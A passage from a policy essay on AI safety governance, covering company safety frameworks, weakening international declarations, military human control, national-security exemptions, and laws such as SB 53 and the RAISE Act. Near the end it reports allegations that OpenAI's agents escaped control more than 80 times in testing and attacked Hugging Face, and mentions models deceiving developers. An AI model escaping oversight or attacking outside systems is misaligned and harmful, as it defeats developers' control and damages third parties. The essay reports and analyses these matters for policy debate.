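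However, the paper is thin evidence that the burden has shifted across the industry. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases cannot show how often such drift ends in failure. Commissions of inquiry rarely examine organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. The comparison with NASA also assumes that AI developers once had to prove their models safe, but most never had to. Before 2023, hardly anyone expected a company to justify a training run, so in most of the industry the burden could not have shifted back very far.

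Some recent decisions were more cautious. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 without waiting for proof that the danger was real. The paper is better read as a warning that safety procedures can fail even when everyone follows them. One of its recommendations, which directly addresses the OpenAI case, is that companies formally record safety objections, answer them in writing, and refer them to people who are not under pressure to ship the product.

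### Telling a working norm from a dissolving one

Anthropic published its reasons for abandoning the promise to pause, along with a record of earlier versions and a long defence by the person who led the work. This is a success if the norm only requires developers to explain themselves, since a company that felt no obligation would have quietly deleted the promise. But a norm that raises the burden of justification is supposed to make some reasons unacceptable, and publishing a reason does not show that anyone could have rejected it.

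NASA also gave written reasons. After serious damage to the seals in 1985, it formally barred launches until it had resolved the problem, then waived the restriction for one flight after another.

Outsiders can judge a revision better by starting with what the old text would have required over the following year. If the revision removes a duty that was about to become inconvenient, they can ask whether the company took on another duty that they can check and that could stop it from doing something it wants to do. They can then watch what happens when that duty falls due. Looking at several revisions together also helps. If the norm is working, some revisions should tighten the rules just as they begin to constrain the company, and some attempts to loosen them should fail.

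Anthropic's record on this test is mixed. In May 2025 it complied with a demanding rule by putting stricter safeguards on a new model, although it was not certain that the model needed them. The same month, it narrowed the security standard for those safeguards, which no longer had to protect against theft by employees with regular access to the systems that run its models. It said that misuse by ordinary users was a bigger danger than theft. In 2024, after finishing one set of tests three days late, it had extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

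Since February 2026, Anthropic has also twice revised its threshold for AI that automates research. In July it clarified that AI tools do not count as dramatic acceleration if they only keep progress at its usual pace. There is a case for this, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress. But suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold improvement a year without AI tools, and that the tools keep it at the usual ninefold. AI would then be responsible for half of the company's progress (one of two triplings) without crossing the threshold on those grounds.

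Anthropic has become less willing to promise that it will stop, but it has mostly strengthened its rules about explaining its decisions. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose when it had removed material from a public report, but it also relaxed the rule on who must see the complete version, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

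The next informative case would be a Risk Report in which Anthropic judges the danger to be high and relies on its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead. If the board or the trust refused to approve the report and this delayed a model's release, the norm would be working. If they instead approved a series of such reports, treating each approval as a precedent for the next, the pattern would look a lot like NASA's waivers.

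## Governments, national security and the move from pledges to law

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it had written the promise itself. A government could put the same duty into a law that the company cannot change, or at least require the company to give reasons. Since 2023, governments have mostly issued declarations instead, and these have barely changed what governments themselves must justify. A few legislatures have passed laws on frontier AI, but they took most of the content from the companies' pledges.

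### How the wording on severe risk changed

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that listed help with biological and chemical weapons among the possible severe risks of AI. They also planned to develop proposals before the next summit for thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without protections. China attended but did not sign.

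The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a statement with about 60 signatories, including China. It praised the earlier meetings and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but contained no thresholds and did not mention catastrophic harm. Chesterman recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that many attendees thought it was more of a trade show than a forum on managing AI. A year later, 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration, which Floridi describes in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* as a non-binding agreement on inclusive, human-centred AI.

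The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the language about severe risk faded. The missing thresholds are the most telling part, because ministers had set themselves a fairly definite task with a deadline, and few people seem to have asked what happened to it when the deadline passed. The Midas Project at least checked on the companies that missed their own Paris deadline.

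### Refusing to sign

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address national security.

Britain accepted that governments should address the dangers of AI but said the text did so badly. Vance came closer to disputing whether governments should negotiate about safety at all, which is the more damaging kind of dispute in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account.

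Neither country suffered much for refusing. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that the British government was undercutting its credibility on safe AI, while a British AI trade body welcomed the decision. No other government withheld anything from either country. The United States signed the New Delhi text in 2026, although the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said at the summit there that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Britain is now trying to broker the next agreement.

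Two governments could easily refuse to sign in Paris, largely because those that signed gave nothing up, so nobody had much reason to press the two to join. A government outside the landmine treaty, by contrast, keeps a weapon that others have destroyed, and people can ask what it wants the weapon for.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, regardless of which agreements they sign. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. They argue that it applies even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. If courts agreed, a government that did nothing would have to justify its inaction. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the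 precautionary principle's exact legal contours, and no international court has applied it in this way.

### Human control in the armed forces

Declarations on military AI have weakened in a similar way. The United States published a political declaration on responsible military use in February 2023, and more than fifty countries have endorsed it. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that other governments endorsed that November left this out, although President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the principle a year later.

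A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, began in The Hague that February. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, supported its first call to action. In Seoul in 2024, 61 governments endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. Chesterman finds the same pattern in the long-running United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

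Most of these texts ask for some form of human control or oversight without defining how much. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that armed forces have for decades been setting that amount through the weapons they build. Air defence systems are the oldest example, and 89 states operate them. From the 1960s, designers automated more of the work because anti-ship missiles arrived too fast for people to react. Operators became supervisors with little to do until the system prompted them for a decision, often with only a couple of seconds to make it. Bode connects these arrangements to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire attacks by coalition forces in Iraq in 2003.

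Loitering munitions are small drones that circle over an area before diving onto a target. Some can stay in the air for up to six hours, so the person who launches one may not know what it will hit. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 to attack people without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator always carries out the mission, but it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. Software that suggests targets can also weaken human control, because tired or hurried officers may approve whatever it recommends.

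Bode concludes that states have come to treat a reduced form of human control as appropriate, without ever deciding to. Each of these systems keeps a person involved, so a government can truthfully say that humans remain in control, even as it takes less and less human involvement to count as control.

What armies do is an imperfect guide to what the norm is. A government may build something it would be embarrassed to defend, and if whatever armies do counts as the norm, nobody can ever break it. The Kargu-2's manufacturer evidently thought it had to deny that the drone was fully autonomous, which suggests that a stricter standard survives in public. Bode's evidence is more useful for explaining how a vague promise acquires a meaning. When negotiators leave a term like "human control" undefined, engineers and officers end up defining it, without having to give reasons to outsiders. AI developers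 now use automated monitors to watch models that work much faster than people can read. If governments agree on human control of AI without saying what it requires, this practice will probably become the definition.

### National security as an excuse

National security weakens a burden of justification in two ways. The argument's second premise is that outsiders notice a departure from the norm and ask about it, and secrecy makes both harder. The third premise is that accepted excuses are scarce, but rivalry gives nearly every government the same respectable reason to go ahead.

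The two effects multiply. In the earlier inequality, suppose outsiders catch half of all departures and accept half of all excuses. The loss from a rejected excuse then has to be more than four times what restraint would cost the actor. If secrecy cuts the chance of detection to one in ten, and talk of a dangerous rival persuades people nine times in ten, the loss has to be more than a hundred times as large. (The numbers are invented, but few political scandals do that much damage.)

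Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the claims about rivals that are used to excuse risky development. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles. Some official forecasts had put the Soviet total at well over a hundred by 1961. In September 1961, after new satellites had photographed the launch sites, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States. Until then, anyone who doubted the gap had to argue against evidence they could not see. A claim that a Chinese laboratory is three months from developing a dangerous capability is at least as hard for the public to test.

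Lawmakers have often accepted national security as an excuse in advance. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, lets its members exempt activities that protect their national security. According to Chesterman, the Trump administration arranged for the US government to examine frontier models before release, but the scheme was voluntary and its tests were classified. Officials might learn a great deal from those tests, but outsiders cannot tell whether a model did badly or whether anyone objected.

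Developers can still justify risky work to officials with security clearance, who are in some ways better informed than the public, but those officials may want the dangerous capability for themselves. In early 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US Defense Department not to use the company's Claude models for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and the company went to court, so the burden of justification fell on the party seeking restraint.

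Sympathy for a cause can make a security excuse easier to accept, and others may then use the same excuse. Chesterman observes that many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they supported its defence against Russia. Some international lawyers defended NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as illegal but legitimate, and Russia later cited such arguments to support its annexation of Crimea and its 2022 invasion.

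Some information should stay secret, such as the exact questions that lead a model to explain how to make a pathogen. A workable compromise is to require developers to give reasons for the secrecy. California's law on frontier AI lets a developer remove material from its published documents for reasons that include national security. The developer must then describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

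### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. As of early December 2026, the compact is still a proposal with no agreed text or signatories.

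*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

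The second and third guardrails would raise the burden of justification if they survive the negotiations, because they tell identifiable companies what to disclose and to whom. The first is more ambitious than it looks, because a government that took it literally would have to ask developers for evidence that its own experts say does not exist. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Negotiators will be tempted to settle for a looser reading, with the consequences that Bode's history of air defence suggests.

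Burnham has also put the compact ahead of a British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. International rules might well work better than British ones, because most frontier developers are outside Britain. But if the G20 talks drag on, the government will have postponed a law in the hope of a future pledge.

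### Two claims about pledges and laws

Floridi distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which gradually moves towards binding rules, from "substitutive" soft law, which takes their place. For example, the EU's data protection regulation followed decades of non-binding frameworks that influenced its content. Floridi also says that the EU's AI Act drew on principles from AI4People, a project that Floridi led. Floridi considers most international declarations on AI substitutive, arguing that each new one makes the next less believable and that together they give people a false sense of protection, which reduces the pressure for real regulation.

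Floridi lists four signs that a text may lead to law: a date for review or expiry, an explicit link to a planned binding instrument with a timetable, duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting. The Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts mostly fail this test. The Manchester Compact as it stands would also fail, at least on the second sign, because Burnham has announced no treaty or timetable for one.

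These signs fit intergovernmental declarations better than company pledges. Floridi calls the signs necessary for the move to binding law, but legislators used the commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul even though those commitments included no plan for a statute.

### From Seoul to the statute book

By 2025, enough companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul that California's legislature treated them as established industry practice. In SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public.

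The law therefore requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. This places an almost literal burden of justification on rewriting a framework, which companies had found easy to do.

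New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. In Europe, companies can comply with the AI Act's rules on the riskiest general-purpose models by following a code of practice that also requires a framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it meets the law in some other way. Meta refused to sign, so it must do this.

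| Promise in Seoul | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Required | Required | Give it to regulators, and publish a summary if needed |
| Set risk thresholds | Describe the company's own | Describe the company's own | Define risk tiers |
| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high | Not included | Not included | Go ahead only if the company judges the risks acceptable |

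In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53, the law California eventually adopted. Both states' laws require developers to explain how they manage serious risks, but don't prohibit them from releasing a model that poses such risks.

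These laws may mostly require what companies were already doing, much as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom said of treaties. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly on the grounds that it formalised existing practice. Companies can let voluntary practices lapse, but a developer in California would now break the law by releasing a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, as Google did.

Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less, as in the earlier model. A developer can break a strict framework in more ways than a vague one, so a strict framework gives it more to fear from the attorney general. Anthropic already keeps the framework it wrote for these laws separate from its more ambitious voluntary policy, which it can change without a penalty.

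### California's suit against OpenAI

Pledges can also become the subject of lawsuits without any new statute. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which was written with AI in mind.

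Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The company's promises are part of the case against it. Tech Policy Press had expected federal regulators to use the 2023 White House commitments in this way, and California has now tried something similar. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports.

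The investigation has already produced information that a voluntary system might not have produced. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted documents. Unlike a journalist, a state can ask a court to compel a better response.

No court has ruled on these allegations, and the case is a mixed precedent for pledges. The claim about misleading assurances depends on OpenAI having made assurances. If it succeeds, other companies' lawyers may advise them to say less about safety. The nuisance claim doesn't have this side effect, because it concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created and would apply equally to a company that had made no promises.

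SB 53 might have been poorly suited to the attack on Hugging Face. The law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer, but only outside tests designed to provoke deception and only where the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the incident met those conditions.

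### The bill that failed on the day of the accord

On 29 September 2026, six company leaders signed the White House accord on self-policing. The same day, a Republican objection in the Senate blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that he would keep trying to pass it.

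The record before the signing points to causes other than the pledge for the lack of a law, although the timing is suggestive. A single objection can stop a bill when its sponsor asks the Senate to pass it without a vote, so the episode does not show how a majority would have voted. Hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that broader negotiations were stuck and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation.

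Senators also disagreed about what a federal law should replace. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. A House draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A weak federal law could therefore cancel the state laws that grew out of the companies' pledges. But those state laws have considerable support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

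There is better evidence that some companies would like pledges to count in place of laws. In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not adopt such a general exemption. Greg Brockman, who signed the White House accord for OpenAI, also helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The committee says it wants one national standard instead of many state ones, which is reasonable, but only the pledges would remain if the state laws were defeated before Congress passed a national standard.

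### Telling the two claims apart

The order of events cannot show whether company pledges led to laws, because an alarming incident tends to produce pledges and bills at the same time. A simple count of laws cannot show it either. California, New York and Congress all had the same company pledges to consider, but only the two states legislated, so the pledges alone cannot explain either result. Which party was in charge and how far the executive opposed regulation probably mattered more.

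The way people use pledges during a legislative fight is more informative about whether pledges prepare the way for law or replace it. If they prepare the way, sponsors would cite them as proof that a rule is practical, bills would copy their terms, and companies that signed would find it hard to object. California's legislature did cite existing practice, and Anthropic supported the bill. If pledges replace law, opponents would cite them as proof that a rule is unnecessary, and signatories would resist making their own promises compulsory. OpenAI's letter to Newsom is closer to this second pattern, though the company was asking for a different way to comply and did not oppose all regulation.

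Both claims may be right about different duties. Pledges seem to help bring about laws on publishing and reporting, but not laws on stopping training. If so, a company might welcome a disclosure law partly because it makes a law giving government the power to stop training seem less urgent.

The White House accord will be a clearer test of whether pledges lead to law. After its December deadline for hiring auditors, a senator could copy the audit requirement into a bill almost word for word, adding only a penalty and a duty to publish the results. The companies could not easily call the requirement unworkable once their auditors had started. If they opposed the bill anyway, arguing that the accord made it unnecessary, it would be hard to keep describing the accord as a first step towards law.
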